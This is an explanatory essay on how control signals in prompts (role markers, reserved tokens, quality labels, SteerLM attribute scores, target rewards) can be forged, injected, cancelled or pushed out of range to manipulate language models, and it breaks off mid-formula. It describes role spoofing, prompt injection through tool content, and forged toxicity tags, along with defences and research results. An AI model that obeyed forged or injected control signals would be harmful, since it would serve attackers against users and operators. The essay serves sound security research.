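# Control signals in the prompt as a route for manipulating language models

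## What control signals in a prompt are and who may set them

A control signal is a part of a language model's input meant to set how the model behaves rather than to supply content. Examples include a label such as "helpfulness: 4", a number stating how high the answer should score, and the marker that shows where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Developers like such signals because they let a single model serve many purposes without further training. The same model can write for an encyclopedia or a gossip forum, reason briefly or at length, and follow the rules of whichever company deploys it.

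Control signals usually share one stream of text with everything else the model reads, including the user's question and any web page or email it opens. The control channel, meaning the part of the input through which control signals reach the model, is then open to anyone who can get text into that stream, including people who have no authority to set them.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea to large models in *CTRL*. They trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters, the largest publicly released at the time, on 140 gigabytes of text. Each stretch of text began with a control code naming its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular subreddit. CTRL thus learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given the code c, whereas an ordinary language model learns p(x). Codes could also be combined. Given only the code for reviews and a rating of 5.0, the model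 praised a hair product; with a rating of 1.0, it complained about a flimsy case and a screen protector that did not fit. The rating steered the output because good ratings accompany praise in the training data. Conditional training means training a model on examples labelled with their own properties, so that the labels can later steer its output.

### From a conversation to a sequence of tokens

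Before a language model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model has one learned vector, a list of numbers, for each vocabulary entry, and these vectors are its only input. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, according to Qwen's *Key Concepts*. Of these, 151,643 encode text; "tokenization", for example, becomes "token" and "ization". The other three are reserved tokens, set aside for structure, which mark the end of a document, the start of a conversation turn and the end of a turn.

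A short conversation from the same page shows how they work. The operator, who deploys the model and writes its instructions, has written "You are a cat." The user writes "hello". The application stores these as a list of two messages, each with a role and some content. The chat template, a fixed format that comes with the model, turns the list into one sequence. The sequence starts with the reserved token that opens a turn, number 151,644, followed by the ordinary word "system", a line break, the operator's sentence as ordinary tokens, and the closing token, number 151,645. The template repeats the pattern with the word "user" and the user's "hello". It then adds another opening token and the word "assistant", but no closing token. The model continues the sequence from there, one token at a time, with a reply that starts with "Meow" in Qwen's example.

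Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for users of its software library, warns that without that last opening token a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering. The model is still continuing a sequence of tokens, and the markers make that sequence look like a conversation. The markers also differ between models. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records entirely different token sequences for the same role in different model families. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base, one of which wraps user messages in a pair of markers while the other names each speaker, and says that the wrong markers would make either perform drastically worse. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its own open models, explains that input without the expected format lies outside what the model saw in training.

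Most formats have four roles. The system role contains the operator's instructions, the user role contains messages from whoever is talking to the deployed model, and the assistant role contains the model's output. The tool role contains the results when the model runs a search, opens a mailbox or calls some other program. Much of this is untrusted content, meaning text from third parties whom neither the operator nor the user has vetted.

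Formats do not agree on where to put this last kind of text. Qwen places tool results inside a user turn, between tags, and treats them as "special user messages". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), an early version of the company's rules for its models, described the user role as input from end users "or a catch-all for data". In the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI gives tools a role of their own and ranks it last of five, after system, developer, user and assistant. (The developer role there holds what most people would call the system prompt.)

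Developers introduced reserved tokens to fix problems with early chat formats, which marked the speakers with plain words such as "human" and "assistant" followed by a colon. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) explains that its developers abandoned this approach because the words are common and a model can have trouble telling a speaker label from the same word in a story. They adopted a format from OpenAI whose markers never occur in the text of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Security was another reason for the change. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes how the company's first tokenizer encoded the marker around a user's message as ordinary text, so a user could type the same marker in the middle of a message and break the template. The company's later tokenizers insert the marker directly as a number that no typed text should ever produce.

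Whether a marker typed in a prompt becomes a control signal depends on the software between the user and the model. Qwen's *Tokenization note* gives the example of a harmless line of code that prints the text of the end-of-document marker. A tokenizer can turn this line into eight ordinary tokens, which the note calls correct, or into four tokens, one of which is the reserved token 151,643. Both sequences represent the same characters. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the marker that opens a turn in Qwen3. Its twelve characters can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and the logs look identical either way. Whoever runs the server, not the person who typed the characters, controls which version the model gets.

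Reserved tokens make it easy in principle to work out who is speaking. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) give the rule, which is to find the most recent reserved marker and read the role word after it. Ordinary training does not force a model to learn exactly this rule, because in ordinary conversations the style of a message indicates who wrote it almost as reliably.

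### The kinds of signal

Role markers are the most common control signals, but there are several others.

| Signal | What it states | Who should set it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute tag | A property the output should have, such as helpfulness 4 | Annotators in training, the operator afterwards |
| Target reward | How high the output should score | The operator |
| Preference weights | How much each of several goals should count | The operator, or the user if the operator offers the choice |
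| Mode code | Which of several trained ways of behaving to use | The model's developer or the operator |
| Role marker | Whose message begins or ends | The application, through the chat template |

A control signal can look like ordinary text. OpenAI's example system message for gpt-oss contains the line "Reasoning: high" between the current date and a list of output channels. This line sets how much the model reasons before it answers.

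Role markers differ from other control signals because they determine the authority of all the text that follows them. OpenAI's 2024 *Model Spec* stated explicitly that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. Each role also has a rank, in what is called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's developer reference defines system messages as instructions to follow "regardless of messages sent by the user", and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives priority to the higher-ranking instruction in a conflict. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) summarized several vendors' documents in one table, which gives operator prompts high authority, user messages medium authority, and tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files none. The table doesn't bind any vendor, but it shows how an attacker could benefit from forging a role marker,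 which can raise a whole passage from no authority to the user's level or the operator's.

### Four failures, two kinds of attack

Forging means writing a control signal without the right to set it. A user who types the operator's secret mode code or a role marker into the chat box is forging. Injecting means getting a signal to the model through untrusted content, such as an email the model will later summarise. The attacker takes no part in the conversation and may never learn what the user asked. Injected signals are usually forged as well, but the defences differ, because an operator can treat tool output with a level of suspicion that would make the user's own messages useless if applied to them.

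Cancelling a signal means leaving the genuine signal in place and adding other text that outweighs it, such as forty lines of insults after the label "polite". Setting a signal out of range means giving it a value outside those seen in training, such as a target reward of 150 when the training examples stopped at 100. The person who does this may be fully entitled to set the signal. The model then has to extrapolate, and the result may be good. Keskar and colleagues also used web addresses as control codes, and made up new ones. One invented news address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced a story about Bush and Blair when it contained the year 2007, and a story about Trump and May when it contained 2018.

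The attacks come in two kinds, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's own rules, typically to get content that the model was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user or the operator by placing instructions in text that the model reads. Damianakis and Psounis define injection slightly differently, as any attacker's text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Under their definition, a user who makes a translation tool write program code has carried out a "direct" injection, and text planted in a web page is an "indirect" one. A made-up story that gets forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there was no instruction to override. The two categories overlap on any definition, since a forged role marker can serve either purpose.

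Many measurements of injection come from two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent gives a model a user's task and a simulated tool response containing an injected instruction, then checks whether the model calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs full tasks over many steps and checks, after the tools have run, whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. The two benchmarks' rates are not comparable because InjecAgent counts a tool call as success, while AgentDojo requires a completed action. A low rate can also mean that the model is unlikely to do the task whoever asks. Edelman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rate by how often the model carries out the same task when the user asks for it.

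### Why ordinary text can change a setting

An attacker does not always need a marker or a code. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why with a simplified model of what a language model does when nobody has told it which kind of text it is continuing. Let f be the setting, for instance "encyclopedia" or "forum". The model has to infer f from the context, so its prediction is an average over the possible settings:

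p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

The first factor is how likely the token is under a given setting. The second is the model's belief about which setting applies, and this belief, they write, "belongs to whoever writes the context".

For example, suppose a rude word has a probability of 0.01 in encyclopedia mode and 0.20 in forum mode. If the context so far reads like an encyclopedia, the model might assign a probability of 0.9 to encyclopedia mode and 0.1 to forum mode. The word's probability is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. If someone adds a few lines of forum chatter and the mode probabilities reverse, the word's probability becomes 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.181, about six times as high, although nobody has asked for rudeness. If the mode had been fixed at encyclopedia from outside, the word's probability would have been 0.01 in both cases.

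A few sentences can reverse the odds between two modes. By Bayes' rule, each new sentence multiplies the odds by how much likelier it is in one mode than in the other. If the odds start at 9 to 1 for the encyclopedia, four sentences that are each three times as likely on a forum (these numbers are also invented) change them to 9 to 81, or 1 to 9, the reversal in the example.

Keskar and colleagues ran this kind of inference on CTRL, giving every source code the same prior weight and ranking the codes by how likely each made a given sentence. For "Global warming is a lie" with a full stop, the top three sources were subreddits for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. Without the full stop, a subreddit for simple explanations came first and conspiracy theories dropped out of the top three.

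A label in the prompt is part of the context, and it works by pushing p(f | context) close to 1 for the setting it names. It can do this only because the label and the setting appeared together in training. Forging and injecting therefore add false evidence about f, and cancelling adds evidence against the setting the label names. An out-of-range value instead causes a problem in the first factor, because the model must predict text under an f for which it never saw an example.

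Fixing f from outside removes the second factor from the prediction, which is why Castillo and colleagues built a model with a separate control input that the text stream cannot change. The first factor still depends on the context. This isn't visible in the worked example because the rude word's probability stays at 0.01 throughout encyclopedia mode. A user who asks for an article on the history of swearing will raise that probability without changing the mode.

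## Quality labels and attribute scores learned in training

The simplest form of conditional training uses two labels, "good" and "bad". Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested it in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). A model trained to imitate internet text also learns to reproduce its insults, leaked phone numbers and untidy code. Deleting all such text deprives the model of useful knowledge, so the researchers kept and labelled it.

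### Labelling every sentence

The procedure starts with a reward function, a program that scores text by how desirable it is. For toxicity (insults, threats and the like), a classifier estimated how likely a comment was to be toxic. For personal information, a detector counted names, addresses, card numbers and similar items. For Python code, a checker counted breaches of the language's style guide. Each program scored the training text sentence by sentence, or line by line for code. If the score reached a threshold, Korbak and colleagues put a reserved token meaning "good" in front of the sentence or line. Otherwise, they put one meaning "bad". For code and personal information the threshold was zero, so a single style breach or personal detail was enough for a "bad" token.

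Standard training maximises log p(x), the log-probability of the text. Conditional training maximises the log-probability of the text together with its labels:

log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Here xᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ is its label. The chain rule of probability splits this into a sum over sentences:

Σᵢ [ log p(cᵢ | everything before cᵢ) + log p(xᵢ | cᵢ and everything before it) ]

The terms for xᵢ train the model to write sentences that fit their labels, and the terms for cᵢ train it to predict the next label from the text so far.

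To get clean text, the operator prompts the model with "good" and samples what follows. After a rude sentence, the most likely next label is "bad", and if the model could write that label, it would go on to produce more rude text. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of the "bad" token to zero at every step. For toxicity and personal information, they also blocked the "good" token, so a single "good" at the start had to cover a sample of up to 128 tokens. For code, they let the model write "good" before each new line and deleted these labels afterwards.

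### How well the labels worked

The experiment compared standard training with five alternatives on the three tasks. The alternatives were labelling; filtering, which discards documents with a low average score; unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of low-scoring sentences; and two methods that give high-scoring sentences more weight. Every model had 124 million parameters, which was very small even for 2023, and was trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens.

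Over 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with labels, about a thirteenth as high. Labelling also reduced general ability only slightly. Filtering produced nearly as clean output and better code style, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3, the reference for general ability. Labelling did less well on a test of writing working programs, where filtering and both weighting methods matched or beat it.

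These samples had no prompt, so nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. To simulate an attacker, Korbak and colleagues used another language model, InstructGPT. They began with a pool of prompts and scored each one by the average of 512 responses. In each of ten rounds, they showed InstructGPT four prompts from the pool, favouring those that had worked best, and it wrote 20 new ones, which they scored and added to the pool. After the last round, the labelled model still scored up to ten times better than the standard one on toxicity and personal information. But its scores worsened from round to round without clearly levelling off, so an attacker who ran more rounds would probably have got further.

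Results for the strongest individual prompts were more mixed. The worst prompt for the standard model produced an average toxicity score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the labelled model's worst prompt. On personal information, the labelled model did worse, scoring 0.058 against 0.036. Its worst prompts were lists of email addresses, which are naturally continued with more email addresses. In these tests, the "good" token came first, followed by the attacker's prompt and then the response. The attacks were a form of cancelling because the attacker did not change the label.

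Labels had a stronger effect when they were present throughout training. Korbak and colleagues trained one model in the standard way on the first half of the data and added labels only for the second half. Its score for personal information was 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 for a model trained with labels from the start. The gap was larger under attack, where the model with labels from the start took ten rounds to reach the score that the model with late labels reached after one.

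### The "bad" mode stays in the model

Training on labelled text teaches the model both p(text | "good") and p(text | "bad"). Each toxic sentence in the training data follows a token that marks it as toxic, so the model learns what toxic text looks like and which token precedes it. Whether the model produces clean text therefore depends on who can write the label.

Simple arithmetic gives an idea of what a forged "bad" would do. Suppose the standard model reproduces the mixture of good and bad sentences in its data, and the labelled model follows both labels equally well. If q is the share of sentences labelled "bad" and b is the average toxicity after that label, then

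0.0141 = (1 − q) × 0.0011 + q × b

If half the sentences were labelled "bad", b would be 0.027, about twice the standard model's score. If one in ten were, b would be 0.13, about nine times the standard model's score. Both shares are hypothetical. Whatever the share, on these assumptions the labelled model does worse after "bad" than a model whose developers took no precautions.

Korbak and colleagues did not test this; their simulated attacker wrote ordinary text. Blocking the "bad" token stops the model from generating it but does not remove one from the prompt. As with the role markers, the tokenizer determines whether a user could insert the token itself or only the ordinary word "bad", which the model was not trained to treat as a quality label.

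The other four methods leave no such token to forge, because the finished model takes no label. Labeling bad text instead of filtering it out keeps more of the model's ability, perhaps because a model needs some contact with bad text, but it also keeps a mode that nobody should want to use. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for safety. They then trained the models further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

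| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| Full method, including a harmfulness tag | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest text made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them.

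### A tag for the software to read

The harmfulness tag in the last row is a token reserved for potentially unsafe content. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions in unsafe passages, in an amount equal to 5% of the passages' length, and never in safe text. The model thus learned to predict the tag wherever the text was turning harmful.

Safe Beam Search uses the probability the model assigns to the tag as a warning during text generation. Unlike Korbak's method, it does not need the operator to write a label in the prompt. The search keeps several candidate continuations at once. At each step it extends them, computes the probability that each one's next token would be the tag, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. It then keeps the remaining candidates that the model rates most likely. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, the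 search drops the first two, even if one of them is the most fluent. The cut is relative, so with probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 the search would still keep two candidates.

This design removes the "good" label that an attacker could cancel, though an attacker's text can still influence the probability the model assigns to the tag. It also moves the control into the software around the model. The resulting model, SafeLM, is openly available, and anyone who runs it can leave out the search.

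Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tag only in fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that follows pretraining. The attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tag was present from the start. This agrees with Korbak's finding on late labels, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing, because the 8% figure matches the full method, which included rewritten texts and refusals, while the model with the late tag had standard pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests timing directly by starting the same set of measures, including the tag, at different points in pretraining.

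A developer who uses labels in pretraining and later wants to steer some other property has to train the model again from the beginning. Castillo and colleagues call this problem pre-committing. To address it, they replaced Korbak's two labels with a vocabulary of 844 features, each of which can be on, off or unspecified. Another solution is to teach the labels in fine-tuning, which takes less compute.

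### SteerLM: a score for each attribute

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from the chip maker Nvidia, was designed as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method at the time. In that method, a model generates answers and training rewards the kind that people prefer, which builds one fixed idea of a good answer into the model. SteerLM trains the model with several attribute scores in its input, and whoever runs the model can change them for each request.

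The method has four steps:

1. Train an attribute predictor, a model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs scores for properties such as quality, humour and toxicity. The training data came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers had rated.
2. Use the predictor to score a larger body of conversations, including those that people had already rated, because human raters differ in how strict they are.
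3. Fine-tune a language model to produce each response given the prompt and the scores. This is attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, and it maximises Σₜ log p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, v the list of scores and yₜ the next token of the response.
4. Ask the new model for responses of the highest quality, score them with the predictor, and fine-tune again on the results.

The scores ranged from 0 to 9 and appeared as a line of text such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". When using the model, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other scores to 0.

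The scores made a large difference. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, and a model that Dong and colleagues fine-tuned on the Open Assistant conversations without scores earned 79.7% of the marks of ChatGPT 3.5. With the human ratings added to the input, the figure rose to 96.2%. Many of those conversations were poor, and a model without scores learns to imitate the poor answers along with the good ones. A model with scores can learn from both and still produce the better kind on request. (GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, which may account for some of the gain.)

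Open Assistant's ratings included creativity and humour, which have little to do with whether a summary is accurate. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore had about 200 annotators in the United States rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a predictor on these ratings and Open Assistant's, then used its scores to fine-tune Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The fine-tuned model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test that GPT-4 grades, compared with 6.29 for the same model fine-tuned on the same conversations without scores.

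Some scores controlled the output much better than others. Raising verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising complexity moved the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1. Dong and colleagues had found an abrupt change with humour. Their model told a joke when asked for one at a humour setting of 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

### Requested scores and actual scores

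This unevenness arises because attribute-conditioned fine-tuning trains the model on responses labelled with their scores but does not test whether a response it writes for "helpfulness 4" would itself score 4. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the original method "does not explicitly enforce" the requested values. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) gives another sign of loose control. Its own version of SteerLM, which differed in some details, drifted far from its starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that the text is improbable under a language model.

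The 2024 revision, SteerLM 2.0, adds the missing check. By Bayes' rule, the ideal model for a request a and a prompt x would write the response y with a probability

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

The factor P(a | x, y) is the predictor's estimate that y has the requested scores, and P(y | x) is the probability of y under an ordinary model that sees no scores. To move SteerLM towards this ideal, Wang and colleagues had it write ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Each response received the weight

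w = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) / Q(y | a, x)

where Q is the probability that SteerLM gave the response. Dividing by Q corrects for the fact that responses which SteerLM writes often also turn up often in the sample.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under both models, and the predictor gives the first a probability of 0.6 of having the requested scores and the second a probability of 0.1. Their weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.86 and 0.14. Training subtracts each response's current share, initially 0.5, from its weight, so it pushes the first response up by 0.36 and the second down by the same amount.

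Two rounds of this raised the MT-Bench score modestly, from 8.17 to 8.28. Both rounds used only one set of requested values, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. SteerLM 2.0 became better at meeting the request that a well-meaning operator would make, but the training did not correct its behavior at helpfulness 0.

### Who gets to set the scores

No one seems to have published a test in which an outsider forges a quality label or an attribute tag, so the risk is inferred from how these models work. The nearest measurement comes from Dong and colleagues, who varied the toxicity score they set for their own model to show that it could be steered. They gave the model 100 opening messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and a separate classifier rated the replies. Average toxicity rose from 0.063 at a setting of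 0 to 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066 on the same messages.

A forged toxicity tag would therefore have made this model about 64% more toxic on average. The effect is real but small for a change from one end of the scale to the other, and the weak link between requested and actual scores may have limited it. If so, training that enforces requested values more strictly across the whole scale would also make forged values more effective.

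Dong and colleagues saw legitimate uses for the high settings, such as writing hostile game characters and testing other systems. They also warned that malicious users might exploit them, and suggested letting users set only some of the attributes unless they could show an acceptable reason for more. A settings menu without a toxicity slider would restrict users who stay within the menu. But the scores are a line of text in the model's input, and a user might type a similar line into a message. The restriction holds only if the software stops the model from treating that line as the operator's, or if the model has learned to ignore scores in the wrong place.

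## Target rewards and preference weights beyond the trained range

SteerLM's scores stop at 9, but anyone who can write "quality:9" in the prompt can also write "quality:90". No training example had that value, so its effect depends on how the network extrapolates. Most of the evidence on out-of-range values comes from simulated robots and video games, where researchers often steer an agent with a target reward and can measure exactly how much reward it obtained.

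### Asking for a high return

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually acts and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. A return-conditioned agent instead learns by imitation from a fixed collection of past episodes, which are complete runs of a task. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards. In training, the network receives the situation at each step together with the return that followed, and learns to predict what the earlier agent did. This is conditional training with a number in place of the labels "good" and "bad". When the operator asks for a high return, the network predicts the actions that tended to come before high returns.

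Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built the best-known agent of this kind. It reads an episode as a sequence of three kinds of token:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is the state of the world, a is the action, and R is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts each action from the tokens before it. Suppose the operator asks for a total reward of 100. The network receives this number and the starting state, and outputs an action. If the action earns 3 points, the software lowers the request to 97 for the next step. This repeats until the episode ends.

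Operators have good reason to request higher returns than the training data contains, because the past episodes often come from mediocre agents and the aim is to outperform them. This sometimes works. Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range and found that the achieved return rose with it on every task. In the game Seaquest, requests above the best return in the training data also produced returns above it.

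### When the request exceeds the data

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared Decision Transformer with a simpler agent, RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning). RvS is a plain feed-forward network that takes only two inputs, the current state and the average reward per step that the operator wants from then on.

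One test used walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that earns rewards for walking, with three sets of training data. The "medium" set contains a million steps from an agent about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-expert" set adds a million steps from an expert. The "medium-replay" set contains what an agent experienced while learning to reach the medium level, so most of its episodes are poor.

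RvS followed the requested return up to about the best return in the data. For higher requests, it kept performing well if it was trained on either of the two better datasets, but its performance fell quickly if it was trained on the replay data. Decision Transformer kept performing well with all three datasets.

In their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues asked every agent for an expert's return, whatever data it had learned from. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, RvS trained on replay data collapsed completely, scoring −0.4 on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. Decision Transformer scored 34.5. But on walker2d with replay data, RvS scored 54.0 and Decision Transformer 53.4, so the transformer's steadiness did not give it a higher score at that target.

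Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer could ignore an unrealistic target reward. A transformer's attention layers compute how much weight to give each earlier token when making a prediction. In Decision Transformer, the target reward has its own token, so the layers can give it almost no weight and base the action on the states and earlier actions. RvS cannot do this because the state and the target reward enter the network together.

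DT-Concat, a version of Decision Transformer built to test this idea, joins the state and the request into a single token at each step, so the network cannot disregard one without losing the other. Its performance depended strongly on the request and degraded quickly once the request left the range of the data. This result is what the explanation predicts, but the evidence is indirect because joining the tokens may also change how the network learns in other ways.

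If the explanation is right, Decision Transformer is robust because it partly ignores its control signal. That helps when the request is absurd but is a defect when the operator wants a different level of performance. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several agents of this type and found large gaps between requested and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, changing the request had almost no effect, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported nearly perfect tracking on the same robot in 2021. Differences in training data might explain the conflicting results, since training does little to make a network use the request if all the training episodes have similar returns.

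### Training on inflated requests

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a repair with two parts. One part shows the network good episodes more often. It sorts the episodes into 20 bins by return and draws from each bin with a probability proportional to

f / (f + λ) × exp(−(r* − r) / κ)

where f is the share of episodes in the bin, r is the bin's average return, r* is the best return in the data, and κ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. Suppose the best return is 100 and the 90th percentile is 60, so that κ is 40. By the second factor, a bin that averages 60 counts 0.37 times as much as one that averages 100, and a bin that averages 20 counts 0.14 times as much. The first factor, with λ set to 0.01, reduces the weight of bins that contain very few episodes.

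The other part trains the network on excessive requests. It takes episodes from the top 5% and adds a random amount to each return, enough to bring it at least to the best return in the data. It then penalises the network for the squared distance between its action under this inflated request and the action in the actual episode. The network learns to respond to an excessive request by acting as in the best episodes. For the robots, the inflated requests went up to about 3,500 points above the best return, so any higher request is still outside the trained range.

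Across nine robot datasets, the repair raised RvS's average score by 18%, from 64.6 to 76.5, and Decision Transformer's by 8%, from 66.7 to 71.9. On HalfCheetah, RvS's score rose from −0.4 to 40.4. More good episodes alone did not prevent the collapse, and on walker2d with medium data they lowered RvS's score from 73.3 to 54.5. Adding the penalty brought the score back up to 73.6.

A simpler defence is to clip the request, replacing any number above the range with a fixed one inside it. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best fixed number depended on the dataset. For RvS on walker2d, it was 0.8 times the best return with medium data and 1.0 times with the other two sets. Clipping also rules out useful extrapolation. When they requested five times the best return in the data for the games Qbert and Seaquest, the original RvS scored about as badly as random play, but the repaired version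 scored much higher than the best episode it had learned from.

### Requests that select for luck

A high request can also fail when the data does contain it. Suppose an agent has to choose between banking 1 point and taking a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 points. The training data has 1,000 episodes, half of each kind, with the gamble paying off as often as expected:

| Choice | Episodes | Scored 0 | Scored 1 | Scored 10 | Average |
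|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble | 500 | 495 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |

Half the training episodes are gambles, which score 10 points with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. In the other half, the agent banks 1 point. Every episode that scored 10 was therefore a gamble, so an agent that has learned the data perfectly will gamble whenever the operator asks for 10, and earn 0.1 points on average. If the operator asks for 1, it will bank and earn 1. Showing it more high-scoring episodes would not help, because the highest-scoring ones are all gambles.

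Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out the conditions under which return conditioning succeeds. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that the same action in the same state almost always has the same result. The data must contain the requested return often enough. The operator must also know the right return to ask for. They proved that, with unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1,

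requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the largest probability that an action has an unexpected result, α is the share of past episodes with the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If ε is zero and α is above zero, the agent achieves what the operator asks for.

In the gambling example, ε is 0.01, α is 0.005 and H is 1, so the bound is 0.01 × 202, or 2.02. This bound gives no information about the shortfall, which cannot exceed 1 when rewards are rescaled so that the jackpot counts as 1. The actual shortfall is 0.99.

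Asking for 1 point solves this problem, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a case where no request works. One of two actions succeeds 99% of the time and the other 1%, but the earlier agent tried the better one in only 1% of episodes. Successful episodes are then split evenly between the two actions, so an agent that imitates them chooses each action half the time. It succeeds in 50% of episodes, when it could have succeeded in 99%.

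Even when each action always has the same result, the data may contain too few high returns. In another of their examples, only very high requested returns make the better first move the more likely choice. The agent that generated the data reaches such returns with a probability of at most 10^(−H/2) in a task of H steps, which is at most one episode in ten billion for 20 steps.

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) analysed success conditioning, the simpler practice of imitating only successful episodes, for tasks where each episode either succeeds or fails. He proved that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, and that when it disappoints, it has barely changed the agent. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent initially chooses between them at random, one round of imitation raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

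The size of the improvement depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the actions' success rates by their average and squaring the result. In his example, that is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001, and the success rate rises by exactly 0.01% of its original value.

The theorem holds in the gambling example too, if success means scoring 10. The two success rates are 0% and 1%, so their average and standard deviation are both 0.5%. The formula gives an improvement of 100%, and the success rate does double, from 0.5% to 1%. But the average score falls from 0.55 points to 0.1. This is an extreme case of what Russo warns about, that a threshold on the return can increase the improvement but depart from the true objective.

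To make the agent's behavior follow requests more closely, Yang and Zhang train a second network, a critic, to estimate the total reward that will follow an action. During training, they shift the request up or down by a random amount and compare the critic's estimates for the two resulting actions. The agent is penalized only if the higher request produced the action with the lower estimate, and the penalty equals the difference between the estimates.

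As the request grows without limit, the agent's choice provably approaches the action with the highest estimate. In the gambling example, an accurate critic would assign 1 to banking and 0.1 to gambling, so an extremely high request would lead the agent to bank. The proof assumes that the data cover every possible action, which real datasets rarely do. As with SteerLM's scores, forged values would also be more effective if the agent followed requests more closely.

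### Target rewards in language models

Luck matters less when a language model writes text for a program to score because, as Russo points out, adding a token to a text has only one possible result. Luck matters again when the score depends on something outside the text, such as whether a customer buys a product or a website responds. The shortage of high-scoring examples affects language models in both cases.

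Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, applied return conditioning to the language model Llama 2 7B. Existing reward models, which are networks trained to score text, rated each response in the training data for qualities such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. Yang and colleagues rescaled each kind of score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prompt contains the user's question, then a short text marker for each quality with its score to one decimal place. The model learns to write the response that received those scores.

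Few responses in the data score highly on several qualities at once. Yang and colleagues therefore had the trained model answer 20,000 prompts with high requested scores, removed the answers that fell in the bottom 70% on every quality, and trained the model further on the rest. Two rounds of this brought the total compute to 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for training five separate models by reinforcement learning, each for a different balance between two qualities.

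They state that the model could extrapolate to rewards above those in its data. Their evidence is a plot for a model trained on a single reward, in which the achieved reward rises with the requested one. They also suggest that SteerLM's small set of whole-number scores may limit such extrapolation.

In ordinary use, nobody types the scores. The user states preference weights, such as 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, and software converts them into target rewards. For N qualities, the target for a quality with weight w is

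- r_max, if w is at least 1/N
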